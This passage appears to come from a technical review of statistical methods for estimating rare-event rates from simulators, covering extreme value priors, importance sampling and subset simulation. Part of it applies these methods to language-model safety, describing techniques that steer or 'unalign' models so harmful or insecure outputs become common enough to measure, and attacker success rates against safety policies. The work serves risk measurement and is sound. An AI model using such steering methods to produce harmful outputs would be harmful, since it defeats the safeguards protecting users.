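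The update can correct a poor prior if there are plenty of excesses. Elsom and Pawley (2023), in *Extreme Value Statistics for Analysing Simulated Environmental Extremes*, describe their entry in a competition whose organisers had generated the data and so knew the true tail. The record had 21,000 daily values, 180 of them above the threshold, and the task was to estimate the level exceeded once in 60,000 days. Their prior, which did not come from a simulator, gave less than 1% probability to values of σ above 11, yet their posterior samples ran from about 11 to 18. The estimate was 196.4 and the true level was 196.6. It was that close partly by luck, but the 180 excesses did correct a prior for σ that was much too low. Analysts use a simulator when they have far fewer excesses, so the prior's spread matters much more.

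### Why sampling error is the wrong spread

Kallehauge (2022), in *Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Extreme Value Theory*, uses the standard large-sample formula for the variance of a quantile estimated from m independent runs:

variance = p(1 − p) / (m · f(x_p)²)

Here f(x_p) is the density of the scores at the level x_p. For a GPD tail, this density equals p divided by the scale of the excesses over x_p, so the standard error is roughly that scale divided by √(mp). Suppose a million runs give the levels 20, 35 and 65 from the earlier example.

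| Exceedance probability | Simulated level | Runs beyond it | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 65 | 100 | 1.8 |

If the analyst uses these standard errors as the prior's whole spread, the prior standard deviation of ξ is about 0.026. Matching that precision with real data would take roughly 2,500 excesses, but 10,000 real trials yield about 100 above the lowest level.

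The reason becomes clear when the analyst combines a simulated estimate of one level with a real one. Let the prior for the level be normal with mean μ and variance v, and let the real data give an estimate x̂ with variance s². In Kallehauge's derivation, the posterior mean is the weighted average

(s² · μ + v · x̂) / (v + s²)

If both variances come from the sampling formula, with m simulated runs, n real trials and the same density for both, everything cancels except the counts, and the weight on the real estimate is n/(n + m). With a million runs and 10,000 real trials, that weight is about 1%. This weighting in effect pools the two samples and treats every simulated run as a real trial.

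Suppose the real trials put the 1-in-1,000 level at 45, with a standard error of 2.9. The simulated level of 35 is about 3.5 standard errors away, which is strong evidence that the simulator is wrong. The posterior is still 35.1, give or take 0.3, and ten million runs would move it to 35.01 and narrow it further. But if the analyst adds an allowance of 5 for simulator tail error, the real estimate gets about 75% of the weight and the posterior moves to 42.5, give or take 2.5. More runs then make almost no difference. The allowance of 5 has to come from comparisons with real outcomes or from judgement.

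A similar allowance widens the prior for ξ. Increasing the standard deviations of the two increases from 0.3 and 1.7 to 4 and 10 raises the standard deviation of ξ from 0.026 to about 0.19. Bousquet and Keller measure a prior's strength as a number of imaginary observations. By that measure, the prior's strength falls from 2,500 excesses to about 50, so a hundred real excesses can outweigh it.

Kallehauge also tested the normal update on artificial data. With the narrowest prior, the typical error was about a tenth of the error from the sample alone. But the test drew each true quantile from the prior, so the prior was correct by construction. A prior taken from a simulator of unknown accuracy may be wrong, and Kallehauge leaves uncertain prior information to future work.

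### How a modest quantile error grows

With levels of 20, 35 and 65, the increases double at each step, so the 1-in-100,000 level is 125, as before. The next increase is 120, so the 1-in-a-million level is 245.

If the simulator gives 55 for the third level instead of 65, the increases are 15 and 20 and the factor is 4/3. The next two increases shrink to about 27 and 36, and the 1-in-a-million level is about 117. A 15% error at the highest simulated level therefore leads to an error of more than 50% at the 1-in-a-million level.

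The effect on rates is worse. If 245 is truly the 1-in-a-million level, the simulator with the third level at 55 gives a chance of about 6 in a billion of exceeding it, which is too low by a factor of about 170. Errors in the other direction shift the 1-in-a-million level even more in absolute terms. A third level of 75 would put it at 466. Even the sampling error of 1.8 moves it between about 216 and 277.

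A developer who checked this simulator against common events would find nothing wrong, because its 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels are exactly right. A real test of ordinary size would hardly help either. In 10,000 trials, an average of about 1.8 scores should exceed 55 if the true third level is 65, compared with 1 if the simulator is right, and that difference is too small to detect in one test.

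### Simulated counts with a chosen weight

An analyst can also skip the tail model and build the prior from the simulator's counts alone, using a beta distribution, a standard distribution for an unknown probability. A Beta(a, b) prior acts like an earlier record of a successes and b failures. To update it, the analyst adds the new successes to a and the new failures to b.

In *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems*, Kovaceva, Bálint and colleagues (2019) used this method to assess a system that brakes or steers a car to avoid hitting cyclists and pedestrians. They took 1,943 real crashes from a German accident database and simulated the relevant ones with the system switched on. For each type of crash and initial speed, a was the number of simulated crashes that the system avoided and b the number that it did not. They then updated these priors with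 closed-track tests of a prototype, using dummies.

Because a track test includes the actual vehicle and its sensors, the researchers let each one count as w simulated crashes. With n tests, of which y avoided the crash, the posterior is

Beta(a + w · y, b + w · (n − y))

They chose w = 2. In one case, a car turns left at 15 km/h and a cyclist crosses from the left. The simulations gave a Beta(20, 11) prior. The car avoided the crash in the single matching test, so the posterior was Beta(22, 11). The mean probability of avoiding the crash rose from 65% to 67%.

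The posterior is too confident in one respect, because it counts one test as two. Halving the simulated counts instead would give Beta(11, 5.5), which has the same mean but a standard deviation about 40% larger. The simulation would then count as weaker evidence, which was the purpose of the weight.

Kovaceva and colleagues also tried weights of 0, 1 and 10 for the track tests. The estimated reduction in deaths rose only from 78% with w = 0, which ignores the tests, to 79% with w = 10. For serious injuries it rose from 58% to 63%, and for seriously injured cyclists from 73% to 80%. They call the effect on the cyclist estimates tangible. The overall stability is not very reassuring, because there were only 44 track tests, and even weighted tenfold they would count for far less than the simulated crashes.

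All 44 tests avoided the crash, which is hard to reconcile with the simulations. If each of the 36 tests that involved only braking had the average simulated chance of success for its type of crash under the first of the braking algorithms, the probability that all 36 would succeed would be about 6 in a billion. Either the simulator underestimated the chance of avoiding a crash or the tests were easier than the simulated crashes. The tests of turning cars, for example, used speeds of 20 km/h or less. Kovaceva and colleagues also remark that dummies are expensive and easily damaged, so researchers on future projects may be tempted to run only tests that they expect to succeed. We can't tell which explanation is right from a posterior that mixes the two sources. Because no test ended in a crash, the estimated speed of the remaining collisions, which determines their severity, came entirely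 from the simulator.

For rare incidents, using counts brings back the pooling problem. Suppose a simulator produces 100 incidents in a million runs, and 10,000 real trials then produce 10, which is ten times the simulated rate. The posterior mean is 1.09 in 10,000 with w = 1 and 1.18 with w = 2. It reaches 5.5, halfway between the simulated rate of 1 in 10,000 and the real-trial rate of 10 in 10,000, only when w = 100. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the weight, and the method offers no way to derive it. Counts also ignore near misses and give no information about outcomes worse than the chosen incident level, but they don't depend on the GPD being right.

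### Modelling both sources together

When many places have real data and many have simulated data, a statistical model can estimate how far to trust the simulator, so the analyst doesn't have to decide. White, Blanton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* for extreme sea levels along the US East and Gulf Coasts between 1979 and 2021. They used 29 tide gauges, each with 34 to 43 yearly maxima, and 100 other sites where ADCIRC, a physical ocean model, had reconstructed hourly sea levels from historical weather. No site had both kinds of data, but the gauges were typically only about 22 km from a simulated site.

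They first fitted a separate GEV distribution at each of the 129 sites. At the gauges, they let the location parameter change over time, because the yearly maxima were typically rising by 4.6 mm a year. The simulated maxima had almost no trend, since ADCIRC's inputs left out long-term sea-level rise. Without this adjustment, the results from the two sources would have been slightly less comparable.

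In the second stage, every point on the coast has six unknown parameters, three for what a gauge would record there and three for what ADCIRC would produce. The model represents each parameter as a weighted sum of the same six random spatial patterns. The correlation between a gauge parameter and its simulated counterpart determines how much the data on one inform the estimate of the other. The 100 simulated sites act almost like extra gauges if the correlation is near 1 and have little effect on the gauge estimates if it is near 0.

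White and colleagues tested the model by hiding one gauge at a time and predicting its 100-year level from everything else. Including the simulations reduced the typical error by 35%, from 0.724 m to 0.467 m. The true 100-year level is unknown, so they measured the error against the GEV fit to the hidden gauge's own record, which is itself uncertain. They also kept the correlations they had estimated from all the gauges, including the hidden one.

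Most of the improvement came from better estimates of the location parameter, which shifts every return level by the same amount and doesn't affect how quickly the levels grow. Using only these estimates reduced the error by 18%, while using only the better estimates of the shape parameter ξ, which controls the tail, reduced it by 10.5%. The simulated location parameters had a correlation of 0.995 with those from the gauges, so places with high yearly maxima in the simulations also had high ones in reality. The simulated scale parameters had a correlation of 0.44 with those from the gauges and did not reduce the error.

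White and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.84 for ξ, but they warn that the real correlation may be substantially lower. When they generated 100 artificial data sets with a true correlation of 0.84 and tried to recover it, the median estimate was 0.45, with a standard deviation also of 0.45. Another reason for caution is that the simulations used the weather of the same years as the gauge records, so a single great storm can push up the estimates of ξ both at a gauge and at the simulated sites around it. The model treats the estimation errors of the two sources as independent, although the researchers acknowledge that some dependence could remain.

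In a harder test, they hid whole stretches of coast and re-estimated the correlations each time. The simulations reduced the error by 18%, from 0.810 m to 0.665 m, or by 36% when the four Gulf Coast gauges were excluded. If both results pool the squared errors across sites in the usual way, the typical error at the Gulf gauges must have been about 1.3 m with the simulations and 1.0 m without them. White and colleagues call the joint model's predictions there reasonable and note that the gauge-only model had almost no data to use. Four gauges are too few to show whether the simulations generally make predictions worse there. But the Gulf has the heaviest tails on the coast, and the nearest remaining gauge was more than 500 km away, so the joint model relied most on the simulator in the place where it apparently did worst.

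Return levels from ADCIRC alone were systematically lower than those from the gauges. The joint model can account for this difference because it estimates a separate average for each source, but it still assumes that the simulator's spatial pattern is right. The researchers tested this assumption by looking for consistently bad predictions near clusters of simulated sites and found none. To model a bias that varies along the coast, they would need sites with both a gauge and a simulation.

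Gauge records may have tail errors too. If a gauge breaks during the worst storms, its record is missing the largest values, and the estimate of ξ fitted to it is too low. A simulated record has no such gaps, so when the two sources disagree, the error may be in the gauge record.

Other fields that study natural hazards combine sources in related ways. *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) fits a GEV regression to each observational or climate-model data set and combines the results. In *Flood frequency hydrology*, Viglione, Merz and colleagues (2013) add temporal, spatial and causal information to the flood peaks recorded at a site. They suggest that the extra information may outweigh the uncertainty its assumptions add. Whether it does depends on how many places allow a comparison, and a developer with a single system has no set of sites from which to learn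 a correlation.

### A prior from nearby measurements

An analyst may also have real measurements from similar cases, which avoid simulator error. Kallehauge, Kalør and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory*, studied a device that joins a wireless network at a new location. The network must choose a transmission rate low enough that the radio channel will fail to support it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The lower tail matters here because the danger is an unusually weak signal.

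The researchers had measurements from other locations in the same area, and for each location they estimated the 1-in-10,000 channel capacity and the shape parameter ξ of the GPD. They turned these estimates into priors for the new location using a Gaussian process, which interpolates between points and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They then updated the priors with the few measurements made at the new location.

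They first tested the method on simulated channels, with 500 earlier locations and a million measurements at each. The aim was to choose a rate that met the 1-in-10,000 limit with 95% confidence. With 100 measurements at the new location, a tail model without a prior chose rates that failed far too often, while the version with a prior stayed close to the target. A method with neither a prior nor a tail model needed about 30,000 local measurements, the number the rule of three requires, before it could choose any rate above zero.

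The same software generated both the earlier locations and the new ones, so this first test could not reveal any simulator error. The researchers repeated it with real measurements from 127 locations, using 50 for the priors and the other 77 as new locations. They had to relax the limit to 1 in 100 because each location had only 8,001 measurements, but the results were similar.

The priors became less reliable when the earlier locations had less data. With 10,000 simulated measurements at each earlier location, an estimate of the 1-in-10,000 level that uses no tail model depends only on the worst measurement. Both Bayesian methods aimed for 95% confidence, but the confidence they achieved fell as low as 51% without a tail model and 85% with a GPD.

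The spread of these priors has a sounder basis than a simulator's sampling error because it reflects how much the channel varies between locations. More measurements at the old locations cannot remove that variation. The Environment Agency's prior on ξ has a similar basis. In *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation*, it changed the return levels only at long return periods and left the estimates of the scale unchanged, as an analyst would want.

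Kallehauge and colleagues warn that if the tail model is even slightly biased, more local measurements make the interval converge on a slightly wrong value. The probability that a one-sided interval contains the true level then tends to either 0 or 100%, depending on the direction of the bias, even though the estimate may still be accurate enough to use.

### Use for AI incidents

No published study appears to have taken tail quantiles from a simulator and used them as a prior for the rate of AI incidents. Developers could follow the same procedure, since they can already replay logged conversations and score the replies. To set the prior's spread as the radio study did, they would also need simulated and observed tail levels for several comparable cases, such as earlier models or different kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues have simulated and live rates for several kinds of misbehaviour,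 but they compare the two directly and do not build a prior from the differences.

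## Estimating the simulator's own far tail

A million simulator runs produce about 100 results beyond the 1-in-10,000 level, which is enough to estimate that level. Developers of widely used systems often care about outcomes a hundred times rarer, and extrapolating that far magnifies any error in the simulated levels. Statisticians have long had methods for reaching such outcomes with far fewer runs than plain repetition, and in 2026 five research groups published versions of these methods for language models.

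### The cost of plain repetition

For N runs that each fail with probability p, the relative sampling error of the estimated failure rate is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or about 1/√(Np) when failures are rare. The error therefore depends on Np, the expected number of failures, and an error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures. At a failure rate of 1 in a million, that means 100 million runs.

Whether this is practical depends on how much computation each run takes. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cite a figure of about 10^15 tokens a month for Google's Gemini. At that rate, 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about four minutes. But few developers have that capacity, and a person or program must also grade every answer. Runs in which an AI agent works for an hour take much more computation.

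### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outcomes from an altered distribution in which failures are common, and then corrects for the alteration. Let f(x) be the probability of outcome x in the simulator and q(x) its probability under the altered distribution, called the proposal. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. With N draws from the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ h(x_i) · f(x_i)/q(x_i)

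If the proposal makes a failure 1,000 times more likely, that failure gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate equals p on average, provided that q(x) is above zero for every failure the simulator can produce. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the simulator. Every weight f(x)/q(x) would then equal p, and a single draw would give the exact answer, but constructing this proposal requires already knowing p.

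Suppose p is 1 in a million and a proposal makes every failure 100,000 times more likely, so 10% of its runs fail. In 1,000 runs there are about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1 in 100,000. The estimate is about 1 in a million, with a relative error of 9.5%. Plain repetition would need more than 100 million runs to reach the same precision.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) was an early application to AI. The researchers tested a self-driving system, together with its cameras and controls, on a simulated highway. They measured severity by the shortest time to collision with another vehicle during a run. They found a proposal with the cross-entropy method. Each round of this method draws scenarios, selects the most dangerous (usually between 1% and 20% of them), and shifts the proposal towards those. The final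 proposal produced dangerous events 2 to 20 times as often as plain repetition. The gain in precision can be smaller, because unequal weights add error.

Language models suit importance sampling because they assign a probability to every text they generate, so the weights are easy to calculate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses this method to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed query, where another model judges harmfulness. The samples come from a proposal, which is the same model with a vector added to its internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. The researchers keep the proposal close to the original model by blending in the original's token probabilities or by switching back to the original partway through an answer. They choose the settings with a version of the cross-entropy method.

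The paper tested this on 313 queries and five open-weight models. Estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000, and the paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. Estimating rates near 1 in 10,000 took about 500 samples. But at that rate, 10,000 direct samples contain one failure on average, so the reference figures are very rough. The comparison also left out queries with a direct count of zero. The paper lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are far too low to confirm by direct counting.

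### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

Suppose the failures in the earlier example are of two kinds, A and B, each with a probability of 5 in 10 million. The proposal raises A to 10% of runs but lowers B to 1 in 10 million. A batch of 1,000 runs will contain about 100 A failures and almost certainly no B failures. The estimate is about 5 in 10 million, half the true rate, but the relative error calculated from the observed weights is less than 10%.

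The estimate is still correct on average because rare, large overestimates offset the usual underestimates, but that doesn't help an analyst with one batch. About one batch in 10,000 contains a B failure, whose weight of 5 raises the estimate to 5 in 1,000, which is 5,000 times too high.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, the squared relative error of the estimate is

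(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D is the chi-square divergence between the mix of failures in the simulator and the mix under the proposal. It is zero if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In the example with A and B it is about 250,000, so the true relative error is about 5,000%. The analyst can't discover this from the batch, because D comes almost entirely from failures that the batch doesn't contain.

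Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, observed this problem in practice. They wanted to know how often Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, still writes insecure code after fine-tuning (further training) on secure code. Their method, ALE, reverses the effect of the fine-tuning. For each possible next token, let d be its log-probability before fine-tuning minus its log-probability afterwards. ALE then samples from

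log f_α(token) = log f_0(token) + α · d(token) − constant

where f_0 is the model before fine-tuning and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and values above zero make failures more common than they ever were.

ALE first picks a value of α by a scan that needs no grading, and the researchers then have about 1,000 outputs graded at that value. In their introductory example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5. For each failing output, they also calculate how quickly its log-probability changes with α. The average over the failures, s, is the slope of the log failure rate. If that slope stays constant, the failure rate at another setting β is

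p̂(β) = p̂(α) · e^((β − α)s)

As a cross-check, Reichherzer and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same outputs. They compared both estimates with large direct counts, and also used the counts to find how many of the real failures were programs in the amplified sample. The table gives five of their twelve results for longer pieces of code. Each estimate is divided by the direct count, so 1 means they match exactly.

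| Real failures also found in the amplified sample | Rate by direct count | Straight-line estimate | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 39 in 10,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the top row, importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, with a 95% interval of only 0.8% to 2%. In the second row, it overestimated the rate because the sample included a rare failure with a very large weight. The straight line does better when the sample lacks many of the real failures, but it relies on the missing ones following the same slope. It was too low by a factor of eight in the third row and too high by a factor of five in the fourth, where importance sampling worked well.

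Across all 41 targets, including many shorter pieces of code, 37 of the straight-line estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. That is a good record, although it comes from a single model. But a developer can't use the first column of the table to choose between the two estimates without first running the compute-intensive direct count that ALE is supposed to replace.

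Yang and colleagues try to prevent the problem when they build the proposal. Their method, iterative unalignment, changes the model's weights in small steps. It uses a substitute score, calculated from token probabilities, to move the model towards the failure even before any failure has occurred. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from the original, and the method adjusts this penalty according to how uneven the importance weights become.

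They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, so this is the best-checked evidence so far on very rare outputs, but none of the events were realistic failures. For one family of events, based on the presence of particular tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repetition at rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, even after counting the compute used to train the proposal.

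After training, each estimate on the smaller model used only 128 samples. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the 95th-percentile error across repeated estimates averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. With an error that large, an estimate can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 million from 1 in a billion. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the observed weights can't establish whether the samples cover failures nobody has seen. If the substitute score misses a kind of failure, the penalty won't correct the omission.

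### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let F_1 be the event that the severity score passes a low level, F_2 that it passes a higher one, and so on up to F_L, the incident itself. Then

p = P(F_1) · P(F_2 | F_1) · … · P(F_L | F_(L−1))

If each factor is 1 in 10, six of them reach 1 in a million. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the simulator N times and set the first level so that a tenth of the scores exceed it.
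2. Start from the runs above that level and change them at random, accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that keeps the results in line with the simulator's own distribution above the level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo.
3. Set the next level so that a tenth of the new scores exceed it, and repeat until the level reaches the one that defines an incident.
4. Multiply the shares together.

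Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) say in *SCARCE* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 100,000 runs, with 20,000 at each level, compared with 10 million for plain repetition. If all the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 5%. It is larger in practice because the altered runs resemble the ones they started from.

Subset simulation depends on a score that rises on the way to every kind of failure. Some failures may develop from near misses, while others arise without warning from runs that look ordinary. The procedure discards the ordinary runs at the first level, and changes to the runs it keeps may never lead to the failures that arise without warning. If they don't, the final estimate omits those failures, just as importance sampling omitted B.

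Language models have no obvious score for how close an answer is to a safety violation. Wang and colleagues calculate one from a neural network's internal representation of the answer, for example from its distance to known failures. They first tested this on distorted images of handwritten digits. Direct counts from a million distortions of each image gave an average misclassification rate of 4.0 in 1,000. Traditional subset simulation gave 9.6 in 1,000, an error the researchers attribute to badly placed levels. The average estimates from five versions of their own method were all within 1% of the direct figure. The average rate is high enough to measure by direct counting, so the test doesn't establish how accurate the method is at 1 in a million.

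For language models, Wang and colleagues estimated the share of conversations in which an attacker gets a model to violate its safety policy. The average error was 2.6%, but the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. Between 5% and 25% of the attacks succeeded, which is not rare either. The overall rate was small only because they multiplied the success rate by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as 1 in 1,000. The error rose to about 42% when they switched to a different style of attack, then fell to 2.9% after they recalibrated the method with labelled examples.

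SCARCE also guarantees, under its assumptions, a 95% probability that the estimate is no more than 20 times the true value. This limit on overestimates is of limited use for safety, because a developer deciding whether to release a system mainly needs a limit on underestimates.

Dorman and colleagues also use a severity score, but they tilt the distribution gradually instead of imposing levels. If φ(x) is the score, they sample from

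f_λ(x) ∝ e^(−λφ(x)) · f(x)

for a range of positive and negative values of λ. To generate a new sample, they cut the current text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. Combining samples from all the values of λ gives an estimate of the score's whole distribution. An analyst who wants several tail quantiles for a prior can read them off that distribution, whereas an estimator for a single rate provides only one.

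They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, and scored each story by how hard it was to read. With about 400 million generated tokens for each method, the tilted samples gave much narrower relative intervals in the tail than direct sampling. The tilted samples also revealed a failure in which the model repeats one syllable dozens of times and still assigns the text a fairly high probability.

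Accuracy in the far tail is less certain. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their sampling chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they claim only that these are probably of the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues later tried the method on events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000 and report that it found none of them. The method competes with their own, but the result fits a known weakness of such chains, which change a text locally and so can miss an isolated group of failures.

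### Fitting a tail model to a very large simulated sample

If a simulator takes little compute, an analyst can run it many times and fit a tail model to its most severe outputs. Paciorek and Cooley (2025), in *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles*, did this with ACE2, a machine-learning weather model trained on a reconstruction of past conditions. They ran it from 12 starting points, each time through 40 repetitions of a 22-year period, for a total of 10,560 simulated years. The simulation from each starting point took about 36 hours on one graphics processor. They then estimated daily rainfall and temperature levels across the contiguous United States, down to those with an annual probability of 1 in a million.

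So many simulated years made it possible to compare the fitted 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels with levels read directly from the output. For rainfall, a GEV fitted to annual maxima, the most common choice in practice, gave levels that were much too high, especially in the wettest places. A GPD with a low threshold gave levels that were somewhat too high, but they agreed closely with the direct levels once the threshold was high enough to leave 499 or fewer daily values above it. For temperature, the GEV worked, and so did the GPD at every threshold.

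The comparison is strongest at the 1,000-year level, because about ten or eleven simulated years exceed it at each location. Only about one year per location exceeds the 10,000-year level, so the evidence there comes from agreement across many locations. These locations are not fully independent, because neighbouring ones share the same storms.

Rainfall exceeds the threshold about once every 21 years, which leaves 499 values in 10,560 years. An 80-year gauge record would contain about four such values, too few to fit a tail. The choice of threshold matters because the estimates of ξ fell as it rose. With 499 values, 56% of the rainfall estimates were negative, whereas earlier studies generally found positive ones. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that the low thresholds needed for short records may have pushed those earlier estimates up. They also concede that the simulated tail may be lighter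 than the real one.

An analyst may build a prior from very rare simulated levels and update it with real excesses over a much lower threshold. If ξ changes between those levels and that threshold, a single GPD can't describe both, and the prior will conflict with the data even if the simulator is perfect. The analyst can check for this by also fitting the simulated data at the lower threshold and comparing the two values of ξ.

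The standard error of the fitted rainfall levels was generally below 15% of the level, except for the million-year level in the places with the heaviest tails. For temperature, it was almost always below 5%. These figures may be too low because the analysis treated successive days as independent. The analysis also assumed that the same tail continues from 10,000 years to a million, which would be wrong if the simulator produced a separate, more severe type of storm only once in 100,000 years.

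### The distribution behind the runs

All these methods need a distribution to sample from, and none of them tests whether that distribution is correct. O'Kelly and colleagues built their distribution by training models to imitate human drivers in videos of highway traffic. They state that the estimated accident probability is meaningful only to the extent that the real distribution of road conditions and driver behaviour can be estimated.

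For language models, the wording of the prompt can matter more than sampling error. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used another model to reword 309 of its queries 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one query to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Reducing the sampling error for the original wording from 50% to 5% would barely help a developer who doesn't know how users will phrase the question. Extrapolating from test queries to many more queries is a separate problem, and it requires test queries that resemble real ones.

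Wang and colleagues' rate for all users is proportional to the assumed share of attackers. They describe this as a simple rescaling and leave a realistic model of user behaviour to future work.

A weather simulator may also model the weather incorrectly. ACE2 produced heavier rainfall than any in the reconstruction used to train it, which Paciorek and Cooley find encouraging, but they did not assess whether those extremes are realistic. They call such an assessment difficult or impossible by definition for the most extreme events. A 10% standard error on a million-year rainfall level therefore covers only the uncertainty in estimating ACE2's own level, and leaves out any difference between ACE2 and the real climate.

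## Why a simulator can be accurate in general and wrong in the tail

Rare events make up so little of a distribution that a simulator can make large errors in them and still match reality well overall. How large those errors can be without spoiling the match depends on how an analyst measures it.

### How much room close agreement leaves

Let Q be the simulator's distribution of outcomes and P the real one. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event:

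TV(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

At a distance of 0.01, every simulated probability is within one percentage point of the real one. That is excellent for an event with a probability of 30%. But if an event has a simulated probability of 1 in a million, its real probability could be as high as about 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher.

A simple mixture comes within a hair of that limit. Suppose reality matches the simulator exactly in 99% of trials and always produces an incident in the other 1%. Then P = 0.99 · Q + 0.01 · R, where R puts all its probability on incidents. For any event A,

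P(A) − Q(A) = 0.01 · [R(A) − Q(A)]

The bracketed term lies between −1 and 1, so the total variation distance is at most 0.01. But incidents now occur in slightly more than 1 in 100 trials.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios of probabilities instead of differences, so it should be more sensitive to rare events. The divergence of reality from the simulator is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

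The Kullback–Leibler divergence of reality from the simulator is the average, over real outcomes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is in reality than in the simulator. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and infinite if reality can produce an outcome that the simulator can't.

Sorting all outcomes into "incident" and "no incident" can only lower the divergence. If p is the real incident rate and q the simulated one, then

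p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(P‖Q)

Suppose the simulated incident rate q is 1 in a million and the divergence is at most 0.001. The second term is close to −p, where p is the real incident rate, so the condition is roughly p · [ln(p/q) − 1] ≤ 0.001. At p = 0.000226 the logarithm is 5.42 and the left side is just under 0.001, so the real rate could be as high as about 2.3 in 10,000. It reaches this limit if every incident is about 226 times as likely as in the simulator and every other outcome is very slightly less likely.

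The direction of the divergence matters too. KL(Q‖P) averages over simulated outcomes, so it gives almost no weight to incidents that the simulator rarely generates. Such incidents could have a real rate of about 1 in 1,000 even when KL(Q‖P) is only 0.001.

An analyst would need a total variation distance below about 9 in a million, or a KL(P‖Q) below about 14 in a million, to guarantee that the real rate is no more than ten times the simulated 1 in a million. Tests with ordinary sample sizes are far too imprecise to establish either bound. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether a sample fits a given distribution, measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. With 10,000 real trials, it rejects the simulator at the 5% level only if the gap exceeds about 0.014.

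These are worst cases, and most simulators will do better. But several common defects cause errors in the tail while leaving the overall match good.

### Wrong inputs, missing causes and weak dependence

An overall incident rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of input, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose ordinary requests to a system cause an incident once in 10 million trials and hostile requests once in 1,000. If hostile requests make up 0.1% of the simulator's inputs, the simulated rate is 1.1 in a million. If they really make up 1%, the real rate is 10.1 in a million, about nine times higher. The simulator simulates every request perfectly in this example, and its mix of inputs is wrong by less than one percentage point. A developer who can measure the real mix can correct the error by reweighting the runs.

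A missed failure mode is a cause of severe outcomes that exists in reality but is absent from the simulator. Reweighting can't correct for it because there are no runs of it to reweight. The missed mode adds its own rate to the real total, so if the simulated rate is 1 in a million and the missed mode causes 20 incidents per million trials, the real rate is 21 times the simulated rate. A mode can be missed because the developers left out a process, as with the sea-level simulator whose inputs omitted long-term sea-level rise, or because a test set contains no query of the type that triggers the failure.

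A simulator may also be too coarse to produce the event. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulations of the same fluid flow, a simplified model of the atmosphere or ocean. Both solve the same equations, one on a 128 by 128 grid and the other on a 24 by 24 grid. The main error in the coarse version comes from motion too small for its grid.

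Dependence between inputs is harder to check, because each input can look right on its own. Suppose an incident requires two inputs to be extreme at once, and each is extreme in 1 in 1,000 trials. If the simulator draws them independently, incidents occur about once in a million trials. Now suppose a tenth of each input's extremes come from a shared cause that makes both extreme. Incidents then occur about once in 10,000 trials, 100 times as often, although neither input's distribution has changed.

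A simulator can match the correlation between real inputs and still underestimate how often they are extreme together. Many simulators draw correlated inputs from a joint normal distribution. Under that distribution, for any correlation below 1, the chance that one input is extreme given that the other is extreme falls towards zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. For real inputs with the same correlation, that chance can level off above zero.

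In *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) study heatwaves in the Middle East and North Africa. They warn that ignoring the dependence between places underestimates hazards that strike several at once. To address this, they train a neural network on 36 summers of daily maximum temperatures, with an extra training term that gives more weight to places that tend to have extremes together.

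### A severity score that measures something else

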